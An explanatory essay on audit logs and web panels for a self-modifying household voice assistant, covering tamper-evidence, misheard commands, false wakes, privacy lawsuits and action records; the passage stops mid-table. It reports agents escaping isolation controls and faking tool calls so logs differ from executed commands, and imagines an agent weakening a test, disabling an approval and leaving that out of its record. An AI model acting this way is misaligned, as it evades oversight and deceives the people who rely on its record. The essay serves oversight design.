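# Logs and web panels for an AI system that can modify itself: what to record and who may erase it

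## An assistant that can rewrite its own code, and the record of what it does

An audit trail is a chronological record of what a system did, kept so that someone can check it later. Banks and hospitals have long kept them. AI systems need them for the same reason once they send messages, spend money and operate devices with nobody watching each step. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act now requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

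Some of these systems can also edit the code they run on, which may include the program that logs their actions. This raises two questions that seldom arise with ordinary software. Should the system be able to alter its own log? If not, who should be able to?

### The household assistant

In an invented but fairly ordinary case, a family of four has a voice assistant that runs on a small computer in the hall cupboard, with microphones in the kitchen and living room. It answers questions, sets timers, controls the heating and the front-door lock, and orders groceries. It declines some requests, such as when a child asks to buy a game. The assistant uses a language model on a company's servers and pays for each call to it through an API, a connection between programs. It has permission to edit the software on its own computer.

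An event is a single recorded occurrence, such as an utterance heard, an answer, a refusal, a purchase or a change of code. The assistant produces about 2,000 events a day, or about 730,000 a year, so nobody in the family will read them all. Instead, they look at a web panel, a browser page that shows the assistant's state, history, abilities and spending. The panel can only be as accurate and complete as the record it draws on.

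*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-editing agent that handled about 1,700 messages and voice turns a day over 161 days. During that time, the agent made 1,085 commits (saved changes) to its own code.

### Model, harness and tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot operate a door lock. The harness is the software around the model that gives it memory between calls and a way to operate devices. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the layer between the model and its environment. The definition excludes the environment and the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its output.

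Suppose somebody in the kitchen asks whether the front door is locked. The harness turns the speech into text, adds the standing instructions, the recent conversation and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here, the tool call asks for the lock's status. The model doesn't run tools itself, so the harness checks whether the rules permit the tool call, carries it out and puts the result into a second model call, which produces the spoken answer. One short question therefore produces six or seven events, and the daily total of 2,000 events comes from about 300 such exchanges, including automatic ones that involve no spoken question.

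Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, from planning and memory to permissions and the handling of retries. One of them, "verification, evaluation, and observability", includes the traces and logs. The logging code is therefore normally part of the harness, along with everything else the assistant may edit.

The harness also strongly affects how a system behaves. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another. A log that records only the model's name therefore doesn't fully identify the system that acted.

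### What the system can change

Not every piece of code the assistant writes is self-modification. A script that reminds the family to put the bins out is ordinary work. A lasting change to the way the assistant decides which reminders to speak aloud is a change to the assistant. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, draw this line for programming agents by writing the reusable part of the system at round *t* as

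A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t)

Here S_t stands for assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H_t for architecture (the harness and how it organises work) and θ_t for the model's weights. In each round the system proposes a changed version of A_t. If the change is accepted, the new version becomes A_{t+1}; otherwise A_t carries over. The three parts are listed from shallowest to deepest, and a change to a later one typically influences more decisions and is harder to trace or undo.

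For the household it helps to split the list more finely.

| Part | A change in the household | Present systems that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A new standing instruction to keep answers short after 9 p.m. | Some products, such as Prime Agent |
| Tools and skills | A new tool that reads the electricity meter | Several products save learned procedures; research agents write new tools in mid-task |
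| Memory | A note that one child is allergic to nuts | Most of the products surveyed |
| Code | A rewritten routine for passing tool results to the model | A few products in part; research agents more fully |
| Model choice | A cheaper model for setting timers | Some self-editing agents |
| Weights | Training on the family's own conversations | Research methods only |

Zhou and colleagues catalogued 14 products as of September 2026. Eleven retain changes only to assets. The other three retain changes to the architecture, though one is counted there partly because of features its maker has announced. None documents lasting changes to a deployed model's weights that result from its own work. Research has gone further, but only 14 of the 108 methods they surveyed update weights. All of these are programming agents, so the figures apply only roughly to a voice assistant.

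Weights are the easy case for the family because the model runs on somebody else's servers, where the assistant cannot change them. But the assistant can switch to a different model with what looks like a small settings change. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that such a switch can alter what the system refuses and change its costs by orders of magnitude while the interface looks the same.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) separates curating stored memory entries from editing the functions that manage them. Deleting the note about the nut allergy loses one fact, but changing the routine that selects which notes to keep could lose any number of them. Changing that routine is a code change, even though its visible effect is on memory.

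### Four things people call logs

When a child asks the assistant to buy a game and the assistant declines, the refusal may be recorded in four places. Engineers will call most of these "the log".

Debugging output is text that helps a programmer find faults, such as a line noting that the purchase check took 12 milliseconds and returned "deny". Programs usually discard it after a few days. Monitoring data consist of counts and timings, so the same refusal raises the day's tally from 31 to 32. Both serve people who run the system and trust it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) observes that the usual monitoring products for agents assume logs that can change and a single party that both produces and reads them. That arrangement is fine for repairs but a poor basis for settling a dispute in which the operator may be at fault.

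Working memory is what the assistant keeps for its own use, such as a note to ask a parent before buying games. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, describes its main memory file as "not a raw transcript, daily log, or exhaustive archive". A background process condenses daily notes into that file, and if the file grows too long, the harness puts only a shortened copy into the model's input. An assistant must be free to summarise, correct and delete such notes to keep them useful, so they can't serve as evidence of what it did.

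The fourth kind is a record kept as evidence, and from here on "the record" means only this kind. For the refusal at 18:42, it would hold the time, the words heard, the component that declined and the version of the harness then running. Its readers did not witness the refusal, and they need different views of the record. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), users mainly need the consequential steps and the current state, developers the detailed sequence and the errors, and auditors the versions and permissions in force. People affected by an action, who in this house include any guest who talks near the microphone, should see only the entries about that action.

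### Append-only, tamper-evident, tamper-resistant

Vendors use "append-only", "tamper-evident" and "tamper-resistant" almost interchangeably, but these are different properties, and a record can have any one without the other two. An append-only record accepts new entries and allows no changes to old ones. A tamper-evident record is built so that somebody can detect later changes, and a tamper-resistant record is built to make those changes difficult.

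Marking a record file as append-only does not, on its own, protect it from an administrator. Once the family's computer has marked the file, the operating system blocks edits to existing lines. But an administrator can clear the mark with one command, alter a line from Tuesday and set the mark again. This takes seconds, and nothing in the file shows that the line was changed.

A record can be tamper-evident without being protected from tampering. Suppose it is a plain text file that anybody at the keyboard can change. Every night a program computes the file's hash, a short string that changes if the data change, and texts it to a grandmother in another town. If somebody later edits Tuesday's lines, the hash for Tuesday will no longer match the one on her phone. She can tell that the file changed, but not what it contained before. She also can't detect an edit made on Tuesday afternoon, before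 that night's hash was computed.

A record can be tamper-resistant without revealing when someone has changed it. For example, it might sit in an ordinary database on a separate, locked machine, with only one parent holding the password. The assistant and the children would find it very hard to alter, but the parent could rewrite any row without leaving a trace.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained (each entry carries the hash of the one before) and signed, which lets outsiders verify entries without relying on the original system. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it measures how well a record can be verified, not how hard it is to destroy. Anybody with access to an unprotected disk can delete a hash-chained file stored there, even though the file is on the third level.

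### True, complete, unchanged

All of these protections protect an entry only after it exists. Two other things can go wrong before then, so anyone relying on the record needs to ask three separate questions.

A log entry can be false even if nobody has edited it. If the assistant sends a command to the lock and records "front door locked", but the bolt has jammed, the entry is wrong from the start. Entries can also be deliberately false. Gertler and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests. The evaluator METR later found that agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones executed. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such passages, all of them small in scale.

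A record is incomplete if an event is missing or is described in too little detail to be of use, like a purchase entered without the item or the price. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found missing events in SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness that they ran exactly as released. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model. Such a record can mislead even though every sentence in it is true. Across all five harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nothing in a record showed whether it was one of them.

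Hashes and signatures can establish only a record's integrity, meaning whether anyone has changed it since it was written. Dai and colleagues gave another harness a hash chain over its own record and then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own recorder. They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and promise nothing about the truth of entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine.

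A small case that Zhao constructed for teaching shows how these questions differ in practice. An office agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway, a separate machine that all such mail must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The discrepancy is visible only because of the gateway's record, which does not show which explanation is correct.

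### Why self-modification makes this harder

An ordinary heating controller also keeps a log. Its logging code changes only when the manufacturer ships an update, and the controller has no part in writing that update. An inspector can therefore read the code once, check that it records what it should, and rely on it for every entry made under that version.

That assumption doesn't hold for the household assistant, even if it has no bad intent. Suppose an inspector approves the logging code on Monday. On Thursday, the assistant shortens the text it passes between its own parts to save on model calls, and the shortened text no longer includes the reason for a refusal. From then on, the record contains refusals without reasons, and what the inspector approved is no longer running.

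Gertler and colleagues imagine a worse sequence, in which an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally disables the approval that the tool required. None of these steps would necessarily look alarming by itself. They add that an agent able to disable an approval could also leave that change out of the record, if the record depends on the agent's own description of its settings.

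Designers can let an agent edit its own logging code or prevent it from doing so. In *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends an earlier self-rewriting agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can edit parts that include "memory and logging", while the underlying model and the evaluator stay fixed. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) lets the agent write only inside its own workspace and keeps the run records, the component that traces each run, the verifier and the model settings read-only. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lets an agent draft its own operating rules but prevents it from changing the record of which rules took effect.

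A family would not get this separation by default. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks by having a language model read the source code and cite the file and line for each verdict. A second company's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. In every framework, the harness alone wrote its own record. If an assistant built on any of them has permission to edit its whole harness, it is therefore also allowed to edit the only code that records what it does.

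## Recording what the system heard

Much of the household assistant's work begins with speech. Before a spoken request reaches the language model, it passes through several programs, and any of them can drop a word or add one. A log line such as "user said: unlock the door" is accurate only if none of those programs made a mistake.

### From the microphone to the model

The assistant's microphones run all the time. A program holds the last few seconds of sound in a buffer, a piece of memory that newer sound continually overwrites, and a small detector searches it for the wake word. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo running October 2019 software and found that its detector scored each candidate sound from 0 to 1. The threshold for waking the device was 0.57, or 0.43 while it was playing music. Scores from 0.1 up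 to the threshold counted as near misses, for which no light came on and no audio left the device.

Once triggered, the Echo streamed sound to Amazon, starting about half a second before the wake word. A larger recogniser there checked for the wake word again. If it found none, the server stopped the stream, but by then the Echo had uploaded at least one or two seconds of speech.

Some assistants start listening when touched or after asking a question. A speech detector then has to find where the talking begins and ends. If two people talk at once, another program tries to separate the voices and may match one of them to a stored voice profile. Schönherr and colleagues note that a similar voice or a recording can falsely match a stored profile. Any log entry that names the speaker should therefore label the name as a guess.

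Next, the speech recogniser turns the sound into text, called the transcript. The harness puts this text into the model's input, and may first add the name of the room, rewrite numbers or shorten the text. Some newer systems skip transcription. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) covers audio-native models, which take in sound directly, and models that can write a tool call while the user is still talking. If the assistant used an audio-native model, any transcript in the record would come from a separate program and would not have been part of the model's input.

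### "Don't unlock the door"

Suppose the doorbell rings while a father is in the kitchen with the tap running. He says the wake word and then "don't unlock the door", but the speech recogniser returns "unlock the door" and the assistant unlocks it. When the family tries to find out what went wrong, "what the assistant heard" could mean the sound, the transcript or the text that the model received.

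A recording of the sound can show that the father said "don't", or that the tap drowned the word out, but not whom he was talking to. The transcript shows only what the recogniser produced. Here it reads like an order from the father, so a family that kept only the transcript would probably blame him.

The text the model received helps locate the fault. If it matches the faulty transcript, the harness passed on what it got and the model followed the text it received. If the transcript contained "don't" and the model's text did not, the harness dropped the word, perhaps because of a change the assistant made to its own code. If both contained "don't", the model is at fault, which does happen. *Voice Agents* cites a benchmark of 278 customer-service tasks on which audio-native systems succeeded at the first attempt in 31–51% of cases with clean sound and 26–38% in realistic conditions. The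 benchmark's developers traced a substantial part of the failures related to voice and noise to the agent's behaviour, not only to its hearing.

Losing a "don't" is among the most harmful single errors a speech recogniser can make. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) took the correct transcripts of 210 spoken commands, made one small edit at a time and had a language model produce the tool call. Editing a negation lowered the share of correct calls by 25.7 percentage points, and editing a number lowered it by 21.9. Edits to unimportant words lowered it by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Among mistakes made by three real recognisers, a wrong action followed 20 of the 42 that touched a negation, compared with 19 of the 201 that touched a minor word such as "the". The speech was synthetic and in English, and the main model was small, so these results are better evidence of which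 errors are dangerous than of how often they will occur in a given home.

A recogniser's advertised accuracy doesn't help much, because the usual measure, word error rate, counts wrong words as a share of all words, regardless of how much each one changes the meaning. *SITAR* (2026) gives four sentences that each lose one "not" and have the same word error rate, 0.0526. In one, the loss reverses the stated reason for choosing a flight, and in another it reverses whether the speaker will attend a meeting. Similar errors appear in research on medical transcription. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), a patient's "not painful" becomes "painful". In *Beyond WER* (2026), a negation is lost to background noise, so a clinical note lists a rash the patient had denied.

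### Waking by mistake

In the door case, the father was addressing the assistant, but assistants often activate when nobody has addressed them. Two studies from 2020 played recorded speech to smart speakers and counted the accidental activations. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television twice and observed cases of 0.95 activations per hour. Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of television, news and speech datasets, which accidentally triggered "Alexa" about 100 times and "Hey Siri" fewer than ten. Phrases that could trigger them included "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri".

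More recent figures for ordinary homes come from a lawsuit against Amazon. *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026) cites evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month. At that rate, a family with two devices could expect two to six a month. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word, and it wrongly wakes about once in a million decisions. False wakes still make up about 1% of recordings because people speak to the device far less often than it makes these decisions.

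An assistant that starts by touch can still record speech not meant for it. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant that more than 500 people, most of them aged 60 to 90, opened by tapping the screen. Over six months, the assistant failed to match 6–7% of requests to anything it could do. Of 3,030 different utterances among these failures, 70.56% were unintended, such as background conversation or a radio. That count would miss accidental recordings that resembled a command.

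Accidental activations are harder to recognise in a record when the transcript looks normal. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes television dialogue that wakes an assistant and produces a clean, complete transcript, even though nobody asked for anything. Their filter, built for Samsung, uses the text along with the sound, the device's situation and the user's reaction to earlier mistakes, such as saying "stop". At one setting it caught 40.7% of accidental activations, compared with 25.4% without the memory of those reactions. It also silently suppressed 6.5% of real requests in a set dominated by difficult audio. Unless the log records each suppression, a person whose request was dropped cannot find out why.

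### Words nobody said

After a false wake, the microphone may be open in a room where nobody is speaking, and some recognisers still produce words. Whisper, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI, contains a language model that the sound is supposed to guide. When there is little sound, it tends to produce fluent text such as "thank you for watching".

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on clips that contained no speech. It wrote words on 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These tests left out the fallback procedure that normally retries doubtful passages. Counting a lone full stop as output raises all three rates to 100%, and Zolkepli warns that such differences in counting can make published rates for the same audio differ more than tenfold. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts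 in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40.3% for clips without speech and a 2024 result of about 1% for recordings of people talking.

Other speech recognisers besides Whisper also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them did so for 25.2% to 35.5% of a set of noise recordings, while a model trained to detect uncertain sound did so for 4.5%.

A good wake-word detector keeps most noise out of the record. About six hours of noise from a collection called MUSAN did not activate any of the 11 smart speakers that Schönherr and colleagues tested. Yet *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 63.1% of noise clips from the same collection. The risk of recording invented text is therefore greatest when the wake-word detector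 has already triggered by mistake. *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019) describes an early Echo that mistook a word for its wake word and then misheard what followed as a command to send a message.

### What a speech event should contain

An entry for the door incident needs enough detail to separate these failures from one another.

| Field | Entry for 21:14 | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
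| Time | Start and end of the clip, to a tenth of a second | Whether the speech came before the lock moved |
| Device | Kitchen microphone | Which room, and what other noise was likely |
| Trigger | Wake word, score 0.61, threshold 0.57 | Whether the activation was clear or marginal |
| Transcript | "unlock the door" | What the recogniser returned |
| Text the model received | "unlock the door", with the room's name | Whether the harness changed anything |
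| Confidence | The recogniser's own scores | Whether it treated the words as doubtful |
| Speech-recognition version | Model, file hash and settings | Which program made the error |
| Audio fingerprint | Hash of the clip | Whether a clip produced later is the original |
| Audio kept? | Yes, with the place of storage | Whether there is anything to listen to |

The trigger field includes the threshold because a self-modifying assistant might change it. If the assistant lowered the threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 to catch more of the children's requests, it would also have more false wakes, and nothing else in the entry would explain the increase.

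Whisper's confidence scores estimate how probable its words were, on average, and how likely it is that the clip contained no speech. Whisper calculates both scores itself, and it can rate an invented sentence as highly probable. Software that runs Whisper can use these scores to reject doubtful passages, but Zolkepli found that vLLM, a common program for running models, doesn't offer the necessary settings. Each log entry should therefore list the checks that were active.

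The version matters just as much. Zolkepli tested five versions of Whisper on the same 42 clips of room tone, and they wrote words for between 16.7% and 85.7% of the clips. The version with the lowest rate recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people really had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the version it was derived from. If the assistant had switched from the original version to the derived one in March, the record would show fewer strange commands afterwards and more requests that went unheard. Without the version field, the family might conclude that its own habits had changed.

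### Audio, transcript or fingerprint

Keeping the audio gives the best evidence. Anyone can play the clip from 21:14, or run a better recogniser over it, and check for the "don't". The clips need little storage. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a four-second clip takes 128 kB, and 300 clips a day add up to about 14 GB a year. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a clip also captures tone of voice, background talk and anyone else in the room. People outside the household may also obtain the recordings. *Using Amazon Alexa APIs as a Source of Digital Evidence* (2020) reports that a US judge ordered Amazon to hand over recordings from an Echo in a house where a double homicide took place in January 2017.

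Keeping only a transcript is less intrusive than keeping the audio, but it preserves the recogniser's mistakes without the recording needed to detect them. The transcript also still contains what people said. In the Amazon case, the judge assumed for the purposes of the ruling that the company kept transcripts even after users had asked it to delete the audio. A panel that offers to "delete recordings" should make clear whether this also deletes the transcripts.

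The hash of a clip doesn't reveal what anyone said, and it can help prove what was said only if somebody still has the original file. A recording of the same moment from the father's phone would have a different hash, and so would a compressed copy of the assistant's own clip. Hashing a transcript gives less privacy than it seems to, because someone could hash a few thousand likely commands and look for a match.

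A fourth option is to keep a description of the sound. The Samsung filter stores features such as the type of background noise and the speed of speech, but no raw audio or verbatim transcript. These features are enough to help the filter avoid repeating a mistake, but nobody could use them to work out whether the father said "don't".

This household could reasonably keep the transcript, the model's text and the audio's hash for every request, and keep the audio itself only when the assistant unlocked, bought or sent something. But this rule discards the audio of a command that the assistant misheard as something harmless. If the father says "lock the door" and the assistant tells him a joke, the system discards the clip because the assistant took none of those actions. Keeping every clip for a day, so that somebody can object before it is deleted, would mostly fix this problem.

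### Guests, children and consent

People who give an assistant an order should expect it to record the order. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington took roughly this view in March 2026, reasoning that an Alexa device can carry out a command only by recording it, so deliberate use implies consent. The court treated false wakes differently because they capture conversations between people who aren't using the device. A household member who never registered the device doesn't consent to that just because Amazon has published its policies online.

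Much of the ruling then depended on who had set up the device. One man lost his wiretapping claims because his wife had registered their device with his authority. A woman whose husband had bought and installed theirs kept her claims over false wakes. Under Washington law, those claims cover only recordings made before she sued in 2021, because she clearly knew the risk after that. Two other plaintiffs, in Florida and Maryland, can also continue. The court dismissed the named plaintiffs' separate consumer-protection claim, and in May 2026 Amazon was opposing an attempt to reinstate it for the whole class (Adlin, 2026, *Amazon Fights Revival Of Class Claim In Alexa Recording Suit*).

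Earlier in the same case, the judge refused to let people who had not registered a device sue as a group under state wiretap laws, because they had no method for working out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person (MLex, *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon*, 2025). Voice profiles might supply such a count, but a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents who say that Amazon's voiceprints broke the state's biometric privacy law. As of October 2026, the Illinois case had not settled, and mediation was set for the 29th of that month (Levine, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, 2025).

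Apple and Google have both settled lawsuits over recordings made by their voice assistants. The Siri case grew out of a 2019 report by a contractor whose job was to listen to recordings, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* A judge approved Apple's $95 million settlement in October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey Dannenberg, a law firm on the users' side. TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* dates the first payments to January 2026. Google's $68 million settlement won approval on 13 October 2026. National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* explains that it covers members of a user's household who were recorded when the assistant activated by mistake, with an estimated $2 to $10 for each. Google denies wrongdoing, and the settlement does not decide whether the recordings were lawful.

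A family that runs its own recorder is partly in the same position as these companies were. Telling guests about the microphones and giving them a mute button they can reach is a sensible minimum. It may not be enough everywhere, because the court in the Amazon case applied the law of the place where each recording happened, and those laws differ.

Children need more care because they can't give meaningful consent, and a visiting child's parents may not know that the microphones exist. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Transcripts may also be less reliable for children. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) describes a recording that cut a child off mid-word, for which the recogniser wrote down the whole word. Such errors are a reason to keep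 the audio, but audio is also the most sensitive record. A transcript is enough when little is at stake, such as when the assistant refuses to buy a game.

### Speech that triggered nothing

The case for recording everything is that a record of activations alone omits the requests the system missed. Suppose one of the children shouts at the assistant to stop the oven timer and it doesn't react. With only activations recorded, the family can't tell whether the child forgot the wake word, the detector missed it or a filter suppressed the request. This gap matters for a system that can edit its own detector, because if a change stopped it from recognizing one person's voice, the only sign would be that it didn't respond.

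The case against continuous recording seems stronger to me as a general rule for homes, because the recording would contain every private conversation in the house, including those of guests who never addressed the assistant. The court in the Amazon case was also least willing to infer consent for this kind of recording.

A continuous transcript would also be inaccurate. A day contains 2,880 half-minute stretches. If 2,000 of them had no speech, and Whisper, run without a speech detector, invented text as often as it did on Zolkepli's room tone, the transcript would include about 1,240 passages a day that nobody said.

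A compromise is to record the detector's decision without audio or a transcript. Each near miss would leave an entry with the time, the microphone, the score and the threshold. A filter that suppresses a request would leave a similar entry. If near misses doubled in the week after the assistant edited its detector, somebody could look into the edit. The entries would still reveal roughly when people were at home and talking, and nobody could use them to prove what the child shouted. A family with a frail member, for whom a missed call for help would be serious, might reasonably keep a few seconds of audio from every near miss if everyone in the home agrees.

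## Recording answers, refusals and actions

After the harness passes a request to the model, the assistant may answer it, decline it or act on it. Actions need the fullest log entries because they have effects outside the conversation, such as an unlocked door or a paid order, and because several programs, and sometimes a person, contribute to each action.

### Eight fields for one action

The Agent Flight Recorder, built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, records each action as one structured event with eight fields, which run from what the model proposed to what changed as a result. The table below fills them in for a grocery order, where a separate meal-planning agent wrote the shopping list and passed it to the main assistant. Every event also needs a header, which isn't one of the eight fields.

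| Field | What it holds | Entry for the grocery order |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifier, time and recorder | Event 48,213, Friday 17:23:40, household recorder |
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | "place_order", 14 items, estimated total €64.30 |
| Policy evaluation | Each rule that applied, its version and its verdict | "Orders over €50", version 7: escalate to a parent |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the question they saw | Mother, by phone, 17:23:58: "Order 14 items for about €64?" |
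| Execution | The exact command that ran | Order sent to the shop at 17:24:02, 14 items, delivery Saturday 9–11 |
| Effects | The result, change or error | Shop accepted order 4471, replaced one item and charged €66.80 |
| Context | Sources consulted, with their hashes, and the environment | Shopping list (5be0…), allergy note (c27d…), price list (19f4…); live system |
| Code version | Hashes of the agent, its tools and its skills | Harness 9c41…, ordering tool 77ae… |
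| Delegation | The agent that asked, the event in its own log, and the authority it passed on | Meal planner, its event 9,310; groceries only, up to €80 an order |

Intent, execution and effects often match, but the log needs all three because they can disagree. Here the model proposed an order of €64.30 and the shop charged €66.80, so a log of intent alone would give the wrong price. In the earlier case of the jammed lock, only the effects field could show that the bolt never moved. Bindschaedler and colleagues define the effects field as the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. If the lock returns no reading from its bolt, the effects entry should be "unknown", even if the assistant has announced that the door is locked.

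The approval field includes the question because the mother agreed to "about €64", and the family might later disagree about whether that covers €66.80. A line such as "approved by mother" is weak evidence, since any program that can write to the record can write it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. The mother could supply one with her phone but not with a spoken "yes" in the kitchen, which might also come from a child.

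If the order had included peanut butter, the context field would show that the model had received the allergy note, so the fault must have occurred after the note was retrieved. The code field would show whether the assistant had rewritten its ordering tool since the last correct order. That field is designed to hold hashes of the agent's own program, tool wrappers and skills. The household should add the model's name and version, because switching models can leave all of those hashes unchanged.

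The eight fields don't become available together. The intent exists at 17:23 and the effects only at 17:24. If the recorder waits for all eight and the computer crashes in between, the shop has an order that is missing from the record. A half-finished entry can't be completed later in an append-only record. The simplest solution is to write one entry just before execution and another afterwards, with the same identifier. A first entry with no matching second entry then marks an action whose outcome is unknown.

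### Answers

The Flight Recorder's definition of an action covers tool calls, approvals, delegation and outside effects such as changes to files. An answer that is only spoken involves none of these, but it can still do harm, for instance by wrongly telling someone who is leaving the house that the oven is off. Answers therefore need their own event type, which should record the request, the text the model returned, the text the harness sent to the speech program, and whether playback finished.

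The entry should also hold the stop reason, a code from the model's API that shows why the text ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven, including a normal finish, a tool call and an answer that reached its length limit. Suppose the model was writing "The oven is off, but the left-hand hob is still on" and reached the limit after "off". Someone leaving the house would hear a complete, reassuring sentence, and the stop reason would be the only sign in the entry that the answer was cut off.

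### What monitoring tools leave out

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, already gives developers a common format for some of this. In this format, a span describes one timed operation, and linked spans form a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the span for each model call to record the type of operation and the provider. They recommend adding the model that answered, the stop reasons and the number of tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. The span for a tool call includes the tool's name, an identifier and the type of any error.

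However, the conventions leave out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer opts in. With the default settings, a trace of the earlier door incident would show that the lock tool ran at 21:14 without an error, but not whether it locked or unlocked the door, because that is in the arguments.

OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for the default. Content is often private and bulky, and the people who maintain a system shouldn't necessarily be able to read what its users tell it. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. The Flight Recorder likewise stores payloads (the content of events) separately from the fingerprints and metadata. This suits the household well because the parents can look through a list of times and tools without reading every conversation, and open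 the payload only when something has gone wrong.

Products differ in what they export. By default, OpenClaw exports identifiers and error categories, but not prompts, responses, or tool inputs and outputs. Anthropic lets companies that use its Office add-ins collect spans for every user turn, covering the prompt, the model calls and the tools. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also began a public beta that exports traces from its developer platform in the OpenTelemetry format. Developers who turn on one of these exports should check what it contains before relying on it as a record.

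The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes that moved, including the agent's version and the number of reasoning tokens. None of them is for a refusal, a policy verdict or a human approval, so a system that follows the list exactly has no standard place for two of the Flight Recorder's eight fields.

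Others have begun to fill this gap. *0033 Observability*, a proposal from Kubernetes, a project best known for software that runs programs across many machines, calls for a span that names the rule behind each decision to allow or deny. Microsoft has an extension that records which guardrail ran, what it checked, its decision and reason, and any findings with risk scores. The reason in Microsoft's example is "Blocked by policy", which would not help a parent understand the decision. The field is useful only if the programmer enters a specific reason.

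### Who authorised the change

An approval on one grocery order covers only that order. Families and companies also make decisions that apply for weeks, and these tend to be kept only in someone's memory or a message thread. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such decisions in the same log as technical events. Its example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompts it used, who approved its release and whether anyone made an exception. In many companies, those facts are scattered across several tools and email threads.

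They define three types of decision event. An approval authorises something, such as the release of a new version. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as "testing is complete". Each event records who made the decision and why, the systems it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents.

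In the household, the father might approve the assistant's rewritten ordering tool after trying it on a test order. The mother might waive the €50 rule until Sunday for a birthday party and set a new limit of €150. Either parent might attest that they have told this weekend's guests about the microphones. If the assistant then spends €92 on Saturday without asking anyone, the record shows that the order was permitted only if it includes the waiver and the order's policy field points to it. If the waiver is missing, the order looks like a broken rule or a faulty check.

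Ojewale and colleagues also suggest profiles, which are extra requirements on top of a common set of fields. One of their examples would require an approval event before any deployment. A similar profile for a self-modifying assistant could require an approval event before any change to its rules, tools or recorder takes effect. A program can check this by looking for code changes that no earlier approval covers, but it can't check whether the father read the new code before approving it. Their software is a proof of concept in Python, and they leave the question of how developers and auditors would use such a log to future research.

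### Six outcomes that sound like a refusal

The assistant might tell a child "Sorry, I can't do that" for different reasons, and the parents would need to respond differently to each. In the earlier example, a purchase check in the harness blocked the game at 18:42. The same request could have failed in five other ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the request for the game | Main evidence |
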